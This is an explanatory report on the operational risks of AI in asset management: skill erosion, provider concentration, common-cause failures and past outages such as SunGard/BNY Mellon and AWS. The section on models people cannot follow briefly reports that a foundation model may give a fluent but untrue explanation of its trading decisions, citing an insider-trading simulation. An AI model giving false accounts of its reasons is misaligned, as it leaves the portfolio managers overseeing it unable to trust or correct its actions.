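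Good work with AI can hide a loss of skill. Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, gave people logic puzzles before, during and after a period with AI help. Those who asked for help did worse once it was gone, and their scores with AI overstated what they could do alone. Participants chose whether to ask, so the comparison is not fully randomised. But it suggests that an asset manager can't tell from the work its staff produce with AI how many of them could do that work without it. In a trial described in *Brainrot* (2026), almost 1,000 BCG consultants did better on data-science tasks with AI than without it, but those results may also overstate what they could do alone.

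The effect depends on how people use the tool. Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly 1,000 high-school students mathematics practice with GPT-4. Unrestricted access raised practice grades by 48% but lowered results by 17% on a later exam taken without it. A version designed to support learning largely avoided the harm. Juniors who try a reconciliation before seeing the agent's answer might therefore learn as much as their predecessors did, with less drudgery.

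### Models that people cannot follow

Suppose an allocation agent cuts a fund's bank shares from 8% of the portfolio to 3% overnight, and somebody stops the agent the next morning. The portfolio manager has to decide whether to buy the shares back. If the agent is a rule-based program, an engineer can trace the rule that triggered the sale. A foundation model may give a fluent explanation, but it may not be the real reason, as the insider-trading simulation described earlier showed.

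Bainbridge saw the difficulty in much simpler systems. If a computer decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, the person cannot check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they look acceptable. She noted that people can monitor the details only if they can follow the computer's methods and keep up with its speed, even when working that way makes the computer less efficient. For an asset manager, that might mean an allocation agent that applies written rules and changes one position at a time, with somewhat lower returns.

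Better explanations help only if people read them. The depreciation software had a function that showed how it had processed each asset, but the accountants rarely used it. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues think the function may even have encouraged the accountants to rely on the software, because they knew they could look up the logic if they needed it.

### What happens when investors lose their AI

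*The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies investors and analysts who lost access to ChatGPT when Italy unexpectedly banned it. During the ban, analysts in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies, and forecasts became less accurate. The effect was stronger for analysts whose earlier reports looked more AI-written.

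ChatGPT outages provide a similar test. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) conclude in *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?* that a significant number of investors use ChatGPT in ways that affect their trades. Trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange fell by roughly 6% during eight major outages in 2023, according to Singapore Management University, where they did the research. Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Generative AI and Asset Management* that hedge funds that relied on generative AI earned 3 to 5 percentage points more a year, after adjusting for risk. The advantage was much smaller when ChatGPT had more outages. A later version of the paper puts the gain at 2 to 4 points. Other investment companies had no significant gain.

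These studies show that some professionals did not, or could not, fully replace the tool at short notice, but not that anyone's skills had eroded. In terms of the equation above, they measure the drop when the AI is off, and losing a useful tool could explain the whole drop. An analyst who produces ten forecasts a week with AI and six without it may have produced six before AI existed.

The table sets out what kind of evidence each study provides.

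| Study | Design | Who | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endsley and Kiris | Experiment | People doing a navigation task | Decisions after an expert system failed |
| Casner and colleagues | Simulator experiment, no earlier baseline | 16 airline pilots | Flying and diagnosis without automation |
| *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* | Randomised experiments | 1,222 people | Unaided work just after AI help |
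| Budzyń and colleagues | Observational, before and after | 19 endoscopists | Detection without AI |
| Rinta-Kahila and colleagues | Case study | Accountants at one firm | Their accounts of losing the software |
| Bertomeu and colleagues | Observational, sudden ban | Financial analysts | Number and accuracy of forecasts |
| Cheng and colleagues | Observational, outages | Stock market investors | Trading volume |
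| Sheng and colleagues | Observational, outages | Hedge funds | Returns |

None of these studies measured people at an asset manager taking over from a failed AI system, so applying them to asset managers relies on an imperfect analogy. A fund accountant can usually look up a procedure or call a colleague, which a pilot close to a stall can't do. The accountants studied rebuilt their knowledge partly from old client files and the software's manual. But pilots have an advantage in noticing faults, because a faulty instrument's reading often conflicts with others in the same cockpit. Almost all the pilots noticed the planted faults, while the accountants noticed nothing until outsiders complained. The analogy seems strongest for fund operations, where work depends on remembered procedures, and weaker for research, where people can usually wait or start again.

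### Replies to the argument

One reply is that automation prevents more harm than it causes. Even if people handle the remaining failures badly, there may be far fewer of them. A firm comes out ahead if

failures with automation × harm per failure < failures by hand × harm per failure

Suppose a team working by hand makes 20 serious errors a year at $50,000 each, or $1 million in total. An automated system makes two, and each costs $300,000 because nobody is ready for it. The total is $600,000, so the firm should automate. But if fading skills doubled the cost of each failure to $600,000, automation would cost $1.2 million, more than manual work, even though the system failed no more often. The firm also needs a realistic estimate of its worst failures, which is difficult when they are rare.

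In medicine, AI's net effect on detection depends heavily on how much it helps when it is on. A meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials, cited by Budzyń and colleagues, found that AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. If doctors gain 8.1 points with AI on and lose 6.0 with it off, overall detection improves as long as AI is on for more than 43% of examinations. Most hospitals could manage that. However, Budzyń and colleagues doubt the 8.1-point figure because doctors in the trials may have done worse than usual without AI.

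The old manual skills may also no longer matter. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues accept this for some skills, such as changing gears by hand in a car with an automatic gearbox. An asset manager can safely lose a skill only if the fallback does not depend on it and nobody needs it to judge the system's output. A fund accountant can forget long division if a spreadsheet will still be available in an outage, but still needs to know which adjustments belong in a valuation. The accountants who lost their depreciation software still had Excel, but they missed a step they didn't know they had to do.

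A second AI might help people diagnose the first one's failure. It could compare thousands of records in minutes and would not get bored. The older evidence on computer aids is mixed. Bainbridge cites one study in which pilots with an autopilot reported planning more during emergencies, presumably because it left them time to think. In another study, a computer aid worsened overall performance because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

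A second AI would have to keep running when the first one fails, which it may not do if both use the same model or cloud. It would also have to be right often enough to save time, which seems hard, judging by the benchmark of failed agent runs mentioned earlier. Staff would still need to know enough to recognise a wrong diagnosis. So the second AI could make up for slow or tired staff, but it would help them much less if they no longer knew how the work was done.

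## What provider concentration is and how it is measured

Whether a second AI can serve as a backup depends partly on who supplies it. Provider concentration is the dependence of many firms, or many functions within one firm, on a few suppliers. People often measure it by a provider's market share, but market share alone is a poor guide to how much damage the provider's failure would do.

### Share, criticality and substitutability

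The most useful definitions come from the Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025). It uses "concentration" in much the sense just given, and market share is the usual way to express it. A service is critical to a firm if its failure could seriously damage the firm's viability, its critical operations or its ability to meet key legal obligations. Criticality varies between firms and changes as a firm relies more on a service. Substitutability is how quickly and at what cost a firm can replace the provider.

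The FSB lets these notions overlap a little, since it treats a service that firms can easily replace as less critical. Keeping them apart makes the arithmetic simpler:

total loss = firms that lose the service × loss per firm per hour × hours without the service

When a provider fails, its market share determines how many firms lose the service, and the service's criticality determines how much each firm loses per hour. Substitutability limits how long the losses last, because a firm that can switch providers doesn't have to wait for the failed one to recover.

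The table applies this to three invented providers that serve a market of 100 asset managers. Each provider goes down for 72 hours.

| Provider | Firms | Loss per firm per hour | Hours needed to switch | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that drafts internal emails | 80 | $100 | 1 | $8,000 |
| Specialist that values complex bonds | 2 | $20,000 | More than 72 | $2.9 million |
| Cloud that hosts trading and accounting | 50 | $20,000 | More than 72 | $72 million |

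The chatbot has the largest market share but does the least damage. Halving the cloud's market share would save $36 million, while cutting its switching time to six hours would save $66 million. The formula probably understates the cloud's total, because a manager's own losses tend to grow when its brokers and custodian lose access to the same cloud. The FSB makes a similar point without a calculation, saying that none of these features necessarily threatens the financial system by itself, but that together they can when a service fails.

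### Two measures of market share

The top-three share is the combined share of the three largest providers. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squares of all the providers' percentage shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a market of many tiny providers scores close to zero. Dividing 10,000 by a market's score gives the number of equal-sized providers that would produce that score, which is easier to picture.

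Squaring the shares gives large providers extra weight, so the index can distinguish markets with the same top-three share. If three cloud providers hold 27%, 26% and 26% of a market and tiny companies hold the rest, the top-three share is 79% and the index is about 2,080, equivalent to almost five equal-sized providers. If the three hold 60%, 10% and 9%, the top-three share is still 79%, but the index is about 3,780, equivalent to fewer than three. The largest provider's failure would affect 27% of the market in the first case and 60% in the second.

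Neither measure shows how a firm divides its own work among providers. If three asset managers each automate trading, compliance and accounting, and three providers each have a third of the business, the index is 3,333. It is the same whether each manager buys everything from a single provider that the others don't use or splits its three functions among the three providers. If a provider goes down, a manager that bought everything from it loses all three functions, while managers that split their work lose one each. The team of six in the earlier staffing example could cope with one failed function but not three.

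Splitting the work exposes each manager to an outage whenever any of the three providers fails. The FSB also warns that too many providers can make a firm's systems complex and hard to manage.

### The layer that buyers don't see

Market shares depend on the layer of the supply chain at which they are measured. Suppose three vendors of research assistants each have a third of the market. The index is 3 × 33.3², or about 3,333, and a manager unhappy with one product appears to have two alternatives. But if all three products run on the same foundation model, the index at the model layer is 10,000, and a fault in that model can reach every customer. If one vendor moved to a different model, the model-layer index would fall to 66.7² + 33.3², or about 5,556.

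Applications can also be more concentrated than models. If one vendor held the whole market but divided its work equally among three models, the index would be 10,000 for applications and 3,333 for models. If the vendor could move work between the models, its customers could keep operating when one model failed, but not when the vendor's own software failed.

In its case study of generative AI, the FSB divides the supply chain into five layers, adding training data to the four described earlier. It considers chips the most concentrated layer. A few global companies dominate the cloud, where data centres are expensive to build and customers face high switching costs. Developing large models also takes heavy investment, which favours a few developers. Companies with many users have an advantage in training data, because their users generate data that improves the service and attracts more users.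 Concentration among applications varies with what they do.

The FSB uses the term "nth-party" providers for the suppliers behind a firm's own supplier, such as the chip maker that a cloud company buys from. It considers them among the hardest dependencies to assess.

Vertical integration, in which one company controls several layers, also makes concentration harder to measure. The FSB reports that large technology companies increasingly combine chips, clouds and models, and that some are securing their own energy supplies. This can give customers faster and cheaper products, but providers may also set prices or conditions that discourage customers from using other companies' technology. Such terms make a provider harder to replace even if its market share stays the same. A manager that runs Google's model on Google's cloud may list two services in its records even though both come from one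 supplier.

### What UK firms report

In the 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, third parties supplied 39% of AI systems, up from 33% in 2024 and 17% in 2022. Their share of high-materiality systems was higher, at 53%, up from 35% in 2024 (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). Materiality is a firm's rating of how much harm a system's failure could do, so it roughly measures criticality.

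Over the same two years, the share of systems that firms rated as high-materiality fell from 16% to 7%, although the number of such systems grew. If these percentages all refer to the same set of systems, firms gave the high rating to about 9.5% of the systems they bought and 5.4% of those they built, compared with roughly 16% of each in 2024. That would make bought systems almost twice as likely as in-house ones to be rated high-materiality.

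A few firms could account for much of this change. Wraight notes that the ten firms with the most AI systems had 43% of all systems, while almost half of the firms had ten or fewer. The distinction between "bought" and "built" is also unclear. According to the FSB, some firms that modify a bought model call it a third-party model, and others call it their own. Even a tool that a firm's own staff wrote may need an outside model, as the Norwegian fund's tools need Claude. The 39% may therefore be too low as a measure of dependence on outside suppliers.

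Three companies hold 79% of the cloud and computing relationships in the survey. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2024) reported that in 2024 the top three made up 73% of the cloud providers that firms named, 44% of the model providers and 33% of the data providers. The top three's share of model providers had been 18% in 2022, so concentration was rising fastest in the layer that asset managers started using most recently. These percentages measure only market share, and they do so by counting relationships, so a manager that runs its trading on one cloud and tests a chatbot on another has one relationship with each.

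The survey also has some bearing on substitutability, because a firm that knows little about a system will probably find it harder to replace. Wraight reports that 77% of respondents claimed deep knowledge of the AI systems they had developed themselves, but only 24% claimed it of third-party systems. For third-party systems, 81% relied on vendors' assurances and on contracts. Among respondents, 40% now consider critical third-party dependencies a high or severe concern, and 63% expect to within one to three years.

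### What firms worldwide report

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) identifies the model developers that firms use, which the UK figures don't. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the centre surveyed 203 fintechs (technology-based financial companies) and 149 traditional financial institutions. The table shows the percentage that used each provider.

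| Provider | All financial firms | Fintechs | Traditional institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (models) | 76% | 85% | 64% |
| Google (models) | 57% | 64% | 47% |
| Anthropic (models) | 35% | 42% | 24% |
| Amazon Web Services (cloud) | 46% | 57% | 29% |
| Microsoft Azure (cloud) | 29% | 19% | 43% |
| Google Cloud (cloud) | 24% | 28% | 19% |

The percentages of firms using OpenAI, Google and Anthropic add up to 168% because many firms used more than one developer. The percentages for the three cloud providers happen to add up to 99%, although 14% of the firms used no cloud provider and some used two or three. The 99% total is more misleading because it looks as if three companies divide up nearly the whole market.

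The 76% for OpenAI therefore measures reach, the percentage of firms that use its models for any purpose. The main results list ten developers, and the average firm uses 2.6 of them. If each firm's use of a developer counts as one relationship, OpenAI has 29% of the relationships and the top three developers have 64%. The index is then about 1,700, roughly what it would be with six equal developers. Both 76% and 29% are correct, but each on its own gives a very different impression of the market.

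The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance describes OpenAI's position as "single-provider dominance", which seems too strong because most of OpenAI's customers probably use another developer as well. But the percentages don't show whether those customers use the other developer for different tasks or as a backup, and only a backup would help when OpenAI's service fails.

The table is only a rough guide to asset managers. Participation was voluntary, small firms make up a relatively large part of the sample, and 37% of the financial firms had 50 employees or fewer. An established asset manager is probably more like the traditional institutions, which use each of the three developers less than fintechs do and prefer Microsoft's cloud. The shares have probably also changed since January.

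### What authorities have not measured

Financial authorities know most about market share and least about substitutability. The FSB surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses, almost all from national authorities. The table compares some of the FSB's proposed indicators with what the authorities were already doing.

| Notion | Proposed indicators | What authorities did in 2025 |
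|---|---|---|
| Market share | AI services that depend on one provider or on closely connected ones; providers' market shares at each layer | Several looked at which providers firms used most |
| Criticality | Registers of critical AI services; AI providers named in firms' recovery plans | A few asked about it, and mostly relied on firms' own ratings |
| Substitutability | Time and cost of switching; number of competitive providers; number of firms with vertically integrated systems | Hardly any sign of detailed assessment |

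Fewer than half of the authorities collected data every year, and none collected it more often. They usually surveyed financial firms rather than AI providers, even though a model developer is much better placed to know which applications use its model. Progress since then appears slow. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that only 18% of regulators collect data on the third-party AI that their firms depend on, and that nearly half have no plans to start within two years.

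Some of the missing data would be easy to get. The FSB suggests using public leaderboards, which rank models by performance and cost, to judge how replaceable a model is. A leaderboard can show that a rival model is about as good on average, but not how long an asset manager would need to adapt and retest its reconciliation agent on that model. Only the manager can estimate this, ideally by trying it.

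### The case for relying on large providers

A large cloud company may be more reliable and secure than an asset manager's own servers. The FSB accepts that well-resourced providers can improve firms' resilience, including against cyberattacks. Suppose ten managers run their own servers, and each is down for ten hours a year at unrelated times. If they all move to the same cloud, which is down for two hours a year, their combined downtime falls from 100 hours to 20. But all ten are now down at the same time, which almost never happened when they ran their own servers.

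This argument is about how often a provider fails, which is separate from its market share, criticality and substitutability. It gives each manager a good reason to move to the cloud, and the provider's market share grows as more of them do. However, Wraight reports that 40% of UK respondents named information security and operational resilience as a major constraint on using third-party AI, more than named any other concern.

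Open-weight models mainly improve substitutability. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so a firm can store a copy and run it on its own machines. The developer can't withdraw that copy or change it without the firm's knowledge, which also prevents the unannounced updates described earlier. According to the FSB, six of the top 25 models on a public leaderboard had open licences in July 2025, although closed models were generally more capable and more widely used. In the Cambridge survey, 15% of financial firms already used DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights.

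If many firms adopted open-weight models, the largest developers' market shares would fall too. Concentration in the cloud layer might not change, because a manager that runs an open-weight model on rented machines still depends on the cloud provider. Small models are more promising here because they need much less computing power, so a firm can more easily run them on its own servers.

According to Wraight, the British trade body techUK argues that financial firms do not need to own their technology as long as they have control and choice. This is also an argument about substitutability, and the formula above supports it, because a large market share does much less harm if customers can leave within hours. But techUK speaks for technology companies, and it is far from clear that asset managers have this much choice in practice, because there is little data on switching times.

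The best reason not to worry about provider concentration is that UK firms rated only about 7% of their AI systems as high-materiality. A developer could therefore serve three-quarters of all firms and still do little harm by failing. This depends on firms rating their systems correctly and keeping the ratings up to date. A tool that summarises news deserves a low rating while an analyst reads the summaries. If the firm later lets a trading agent use the summaries to set position sizes, the tool becomes critical, even though the firm has bought nothing new and no provider has gained market share.

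## What happens when one provider fails many firms at once

When a provider with many customers goes down, they all have to take over its work on the same day. This is harder for a firm than if it were the only one affected, because several of its functions may stop together, and the people and systems it would normally turn to for help may also be busy or down.

### Why a shared outage is harder to handle

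When an asset manager's reconciliation agent fails on its own, staff can open an older matching program, phone the vendor and ask the custodian for a fresh list of holdings. But if the cloud service the agent runs on fails, the older program may be on the same cloud, the vendor has hundreds of other customers calling, and the custodian may be struggling to produce its own records.

Monitoring can fail along with the system it watches. If a trading agent and its dashboard run on the same cloud, a blank screen could mean that the agent has stopped, or that it is still sending orders that staff can't see. The second possibility is much worse, and staff would have to phone the broker to find out which had happened.

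Specialists become scarce because every customer needs them at the same time. Suppose a vendor has 30 engineers, and one engineer needs eight hours to restore one customer. A customer that fails alone is back in eight hours. If 300 customers fail together, the last is back after 80 hours, even if the engineers work around the clock.

Substitute providers can also run out of capacity. Suppose three AI providers each have 100 units of computing capacity and use 75 of them. If one fails, its customers need 75 units elsewhere, but the other two providers have only 50 to spare, so they can't take on a third of the displaced work. Something like this may have happened on 4 June 2024, when Claude and the AI search service Perplexity had outages soon after ChatGPT did. TechCrunch speculated that displaced ChatGPT users had overloaded them.

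An outage elsewhere can also harm a firm whose own systems are working. Liz Oakes, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, lists several ways an outage reaches other firms, including disrupted settlement, an inability to post or receive collateral, and missed margin calls. A margin call is a demand for more collateral after a derivative has lost value. If a fund's custodian is offline, the fund may miss the deadline even if it has the cash. Oakes adds that investors who lose confidence may withdraw money, which leaves firms less able to withstand the next shock.

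A failure is harder to diagnose when the fault originates several suppliers up the chain. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, explain that a model's developer knows its weaknesses but not how customers use it, and that customers don't know those weaknesses. Some suppliers keep what they know confidential, and some faults arise only when two suppliers' technologies interact. An asset manager may therefore find nobody who understands the whole system.

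A shared outage has some advantages. People notice it quickly because it is on the news, the provider puts its best engineers on the problem, and customers can share what they learn. These advantages hardly help with silent errors, which can reach every customer without making the news.

### The common-cause calculation

A common-cause failure is one fault that disables several systems meant to fail independently. Even if only a small share of faults are of this kind, they can remove most of the benefit of a backup.

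Take a main system and a backup that are each unavailable 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If they fail independently, both are out together for

0.005 × 0.005 = 0.000025

of the time, which is 0.0025%, or 13 minutes a year. Now suppose that 10% of each system's downtime comes from faults that hit both. Reliability engineers often write this fraction as β. With q as the unavailability of each system,

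both out = βq + ((1 − β)q)²

= 0.1 × 0.005 + (0.9 × 0.005)²

= 0.0005 + 0.00002 = 0.00052

This is about 0.052% of the time, or 4.6 hours a year, which is about 21 times as much as if the faults were independent. The first term, for shared faults, makes up 96% of the total. The second term covers separate faults that happen at the same time by chance.

| Share of downtime from common causes | Both systems out, per year | Compared with independence |
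|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13 minutes | 1 |
| 1% | 39 minutes | 3 times |
| 10% | 4.6 hours | 21 times |
| 50% | 22 hours | 100 times |
| 100% | 44 hours | 200 times |

A second backup barely helps if the same shared faults disable it too. With β at 10%, adding one would cut the time without any working system from 4.6 hours a year to 4.4. Keeping a single backup but halving β to 5% would cut that time to 2.4 hours. An asset manager with money for one improvement should usually spend it on making its existing backup more independent.

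The 10% is only an illustration, and a firm would have to estimate its own figure. It could list everything the two systems share, such as a cloud region, a foundation model, a login service or a team of engineers, and check how often each has failed. The data deserve particular attention because a backup that continuously copies the main system protects well against a broken machine but may also copy corrupted records.

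### SunGard and BNY Mellon, August 2015

The closest precedent in asset management is a week when BNY Mellon, a large custodian, could not calculate the value of its clients' funds in the normal way. It did this calculation for many asset managers on InvestOne, a fund accounting platform that another company, SunGard, hosted and supported. Investors in these funds dealt with an asset manager, which had hired BNY Mellon, which had hired SunGard.

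On Saturday 22 August 2015, SunGard changed the operating system under BNY Mellon's US copy of InvestOne, and the change corrupted the platform. According to FinTech Futures' *BNY Mellon ‘back to normal’ today after SunGard system outage*, SunGard's backup was corrupted too, so there was no working system to switch to. More than two weeks later, officials still had not identified the root cause and planned to bring in an independent third party to help find it. SunGard apologised and said it was confident that no data was lost, according to Finextra's *SunGard apologises for BNY Mellon system glitch*.

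The failure began to affect funds on Monday 24 August, one of the worst days for share prices in years. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell by almost 4%. The falling market apparently did not cause the failure, but it made wrong valuations more expensive.

There are three counts of the affected funds. BNY Mellon's chief executive said about 1,200 funds belonging to 66 clients were affected, according to the National Law Review. Massachusetts officials later put the number at more than 1,000. McLaughlin (2015), in *BNY Mellon glitch roiled pricing on U.S. funds*, used data from Morningstar and Lipper, which track funds. On Thursday 27 August, 1,308 funds holding $404 billion lacked performance figures, or 4.5% of all funds with net asset values. The data companies counted funds with missing figures, whatever the reason, so their number may include some that had nothing to do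 with SunGard.

McLaughlin also reports that the pricing problems grew nearly nine-fold between Monday and Thursday, which implies about 150 affected funds on Monday. A backlog grows roughly this way when work arrives faster than people can do it by hand. Each evening brought a new set of valuations that depended on the previous day's records.

BNY Mellon said it produced values manually and delivered them daily to the funds "in accordance with their instructions". Pricing a fund by hand generally means taking the last reliable list of holdings, adding the day's trades, multiplying each holding by its closing price, adjusting for cash and expenses, and dividing by the number of fund shares. If one accountant can price a fund in an hour and the values are due three hours after the market closes, 1,200 funds need 400 accountants every evening. Adjusting the last good value by the change in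 a market index is quicker, but less accurate for a fund that differs from the index.

Stale prices can cost a fund's remaining investors money. Suppose a fund was worth $100 million on Friday, with 10 million shares at $10.00 each, and its holdings fell by 3.9% on Monday, leaving each share worth $9.61. If investors redeem 500,000 shares at Friday's price, they receive $195,000 too much, and those who stay in the fund lose about two cents a share. Finextra reports that managers feared hundreds of funds had traded at inaccurate prices during the week.

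BNY Mellon had a new copy of SunGard's InvestOne system installed over the weekend of 29 August, FTF News reported. By Tuesday 1 September the bank had system-generated values for all its funds up to the end of August, and it expected to be back to normal on 8 September, after more testing over the Labor Day holiday. Funds went about a week without normal valuations, and full recovery took 17 days from the faulty change.

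The InvestOne failure could have affected far more money. Institutions managing more than $28 trillion used the software, according to Financial Advisor's *BNY Mellon pricing glitch affects billions of dollars of funds*, while the funds with missing figures held assets equal to only about 1.4% of that amount. The fault was in one copy of the software, and other customers' copies kept working. Customers of a foundation model are often less separated from one another, because they send their requests to the same running service.

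BNY Mellon paid $3 million to settle a Massachusetts investigation. The state concluded that the bank had no backup plan for a failure at its subcontractor, which led to late and inconsistent information for funds and clients (InvestmentNews' *BNY Mellon agrees to pay Massachusetts $3 million over computer glitch* (2016) gives both sides). The settlement called the missing plan "a departure from high standards of commercial honor", as quoted in Reuters' *BNY Mellon to pay $3 million after Massachusetts probe of funds glitch*. SunGard had a second copy of the system, but BNY Mellon had no plan for losing both copies.

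BNY Mellon replied that it had acted decisively "during an unprecedented vendor failure". According to Mondaq's *BNY Mellon agrees to pay $3m to resolve Massachusetts Securities Division investigation*, the bank said it knew of no investor losses. InvestmentNews reports that the bank compensated any funds or investors that lost money.

The SEC's staff looked at the asset managers as well as the bank. According to a summary by the law firm Chapman and Cutler, the staff thought some funds could have been better prepared for a long outage at a critical service provider. In June 2016 the staff published guidance that named six kinds of critical provider: the adviser, principal underwriter, administrator, transfer agent, custodian and pricing agent (National Law Review's *Division of Investment Management Issues Guidance Update Concerning Business Continuity Planning* (2016)). On the same day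 the SEC (2016) proposed a rule that would have required investment advisers to keep written plans for major disruptions. Today the list would probably need a seventh entry for AI and cloud providers, since an administrator's work may now depend on them.

### Cloud and AI-service outages

The SunGard failure hit one bank's clients. A cloud outage can reach thousands of companies, including the AI services that run on that cloud.

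Shortly before midnight Pacific time on 19 October 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, began to fail in its Northern Virginia region. According to Amazon, two automated processes that maintained the internet addresses of a widely used database interfered with each other and left the database's main address blank. The automation could not repair the address, so engineers fixed it by hand in under three hours. By then, other services that depended on the database had stopped working properly, and the last major problems ended more than 14 hours after the outage began.

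The outage lasted the whole working day in London. Customers of Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland had trouble reaching their accounts, as did users of the American trading platforms Robinhood and Coinbase. Perplexity also went down, and its chief executive blamed AWS, so the cloud outage disabled at least one AI model service.

Amazon's account describes two problems that could make takeover harder for customers. For about eight hours, customers could not start new servers in the region, which is how they would usually replace failed ones. For almost three hours, many also could not open a support request. The support centre had moved to another region as designed, but it then received faulty account data that locked legitimate users out. Amazon's engineers also had trouble taking over, because they had no established procedure for restoring the system that manages the servers and had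 to work one out during the outage.

AI model services also fail on their own. On 10 June 2025, ChatGPT and the service that connects companies to OpenAI's models had widespread errors for more than ten hours, including most of the European working day. OpenAI traced the errors to a routine operating system update that cut many of its servers off from the network. The same kind of update had brought down InvestOne ten years earlier. OpenAI's explanation doesn't report the effect on financial firms separately, so the best evidence of that effect remains the fall in trading volume that Cheng, Lin and Zhao found during earlier ChatGPT outages.

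Two competing AI services can fail together if they share a supplier. Cloudflare carries and protects web traffic for other companies' sites. On 18 November 2025, a file it uses to recognise bots exceeded a built-in limit and crashed the software that read it. The ChatGPT and Claude websites became unreachable for many users, and it took about three hours to restore most traffic. An analyst who kept Claude open in a browser as a backup for ChatGPT could have lost both. Cloudflare's engineers initially suspected an attack, partly because their status page, which ran on separate infrastructure, happened to go down at the same time.

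Cloudflare failed again on 5 December 2025, for about 25 minutes. Zerodha, a large Indian broker, lost its trading platform during the outage and told customers to manage their trades through a backup on WhatsApp. That backup is a good example of a fallback with a low β, since WhatsApp did not depend on Cloudflare.

### Faulty updates and withdrawn models

Several of these failures began when a vendor changed something. Oakes (2025) says she has repeatedly seen badly managed system changes lead to failure, and notes that "seemingly innocuous back-office systems" can support much of a firm's business. Fund accounting at BNY Mellon fits this description.

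In the 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, a quarter of the 48 firms that answered a question about vendors' updates said that these updates enter production automatically. That is about 12 firms, too few to generalise from. At those firms, only the vendor tests a change before it reaches live work.

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to computers that ran its software, in finance and other industries. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million Windows machines had crashed, according to Microsoft. Many could not restart normally, so technicians had to repair them one at a time, which took days. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the outage cost the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion, including more than $1 billion at banks.

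A faulty update to an AI service can be harder to notice than an outage, because the service keeps answering. In August and early September 2025, three faults lowered the quality of Claude's answers. One sent some requests to servers set up for a different purpose. It affected 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 at first, but a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic among its servers raised that to 16% in the worst hour. Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Anthropic later wrote that its own evaluations had not caught the decline users were reporting.

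Anyone at an asset manager who read the answer would see the stray characters, but a slightly worse reading of a merger document would look normal. If an agent had processed 1,000 documents in the worst hour, about 160 requests could have gone to the wrong servers, and neither the manager nor its competitors would have had a reason to check those 160 in particular. The errors might also push several firms towards the same trades.

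Firms could delay every update until they have tested it, but this is risky because many updates fix security holes, and AI is making those holes faster and cheaper to find. Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that operational risks will rise at organisations that can't keep up with faster patching. A sensible compromise is to install security patches quickly and hold back changes to a model's behaviour until they have been tested, but firms can do this only if the vendor ships the two separately.

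A provider can also withdraw a model that still works. In June 2025 the coding company Windsurf lost most of its direct access to Claude models. Its chief executive, Varun Mohan, said Anthropic had given less than five days' notice. OpenAI, a competitor of Anthropic, was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, and an Anthropic co-founder said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. An asset manager's software could similarly lose access to a model if a competitor of the model's provider bought the software vendor.

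Governments can cut off access too, as Italy did when it banned ChatGPT for about four weeks in 2023. A five-day notice period or a four-week ban lasts longer than a typical outage, and a firm may not know whether access will return. Waiting is then a poor strategy, so the firm needs either people who can do the work or a second provider.

Security problems could produce the same result. UK Finance, a trade body for banks, summarises the Bank of England's view in July 2026 that a precautionary shutdown of a shared service could disrupt several firms at once. The provider would control the shutdown, which might be right for the provider and most of its customers but still leave one fund with a half-finished hedge.

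### The Bank of England's November 2026 findings

The Bank of England says in its *Financial Stability Report* that cyber and operational risks "have risen significantly", partly because of more sophisticated AI agents and open-weight models. It says that common and critical dependencies can intensify disruption. It also says that AI is making operational failures a more prominent threat to financial stability, when they might once have mainly affected the firm concerned.

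According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Bank's Financial Policy Committee considers the use of AI agents in systemically important functions still limited, but wants safeguards to develop as agents gain authority.

Authorities and firms have begun to rehearse shared failures. In October, the Cross-Market Operational Resilience Group, an industry body, simulated the disruption of a global cloud provider. Authorities plan a December exercise to practise coordinating their response to several simultaneous incidents involving advanced AI, and the Bank will add such a scenario to its operational stress test in 2027 (Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026)). Martin reports that Andrew Bailey, the Financial Stability Board's chair, has asked firms and technology providers to prepare for simultaneous disruption across firms or shared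 technology.

These exercises test coordination well, though whether they test takeover depends on the details. A simulation where executives talk through an outage around a table can show who should phone whom, but not whether six people can reconcile 60 records an hour.

### Have past outages done much harm?

A sceptic could reply that finance has come through its cloud outages rather well. The AWS outage ended within a day, and US share prices rose during it. CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, estimated insured losses across all industries at between $38 million and $581 million, which is small compared with the value of what runs on AWS. Even after the SunGard failure, which lasted a week and happened in a falling market, no investors are known to have been left with uncompensated losses.

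This is good evidence that a short outage is usually an expensive nuisance. It also counts against any claim that provider concentration has already made the financial system fragile.

The record of past outages is weaker evidence about rare, severe failures, because there have been few large outages. Suppose finance has been through ten of them without lasting harm. If each had a 10% chance of causing lasting harm, there would still be about a 35% chance that none of the ten did. We therefore cannot tell from the record whether the risk is very small or large enough to worry any regulator.

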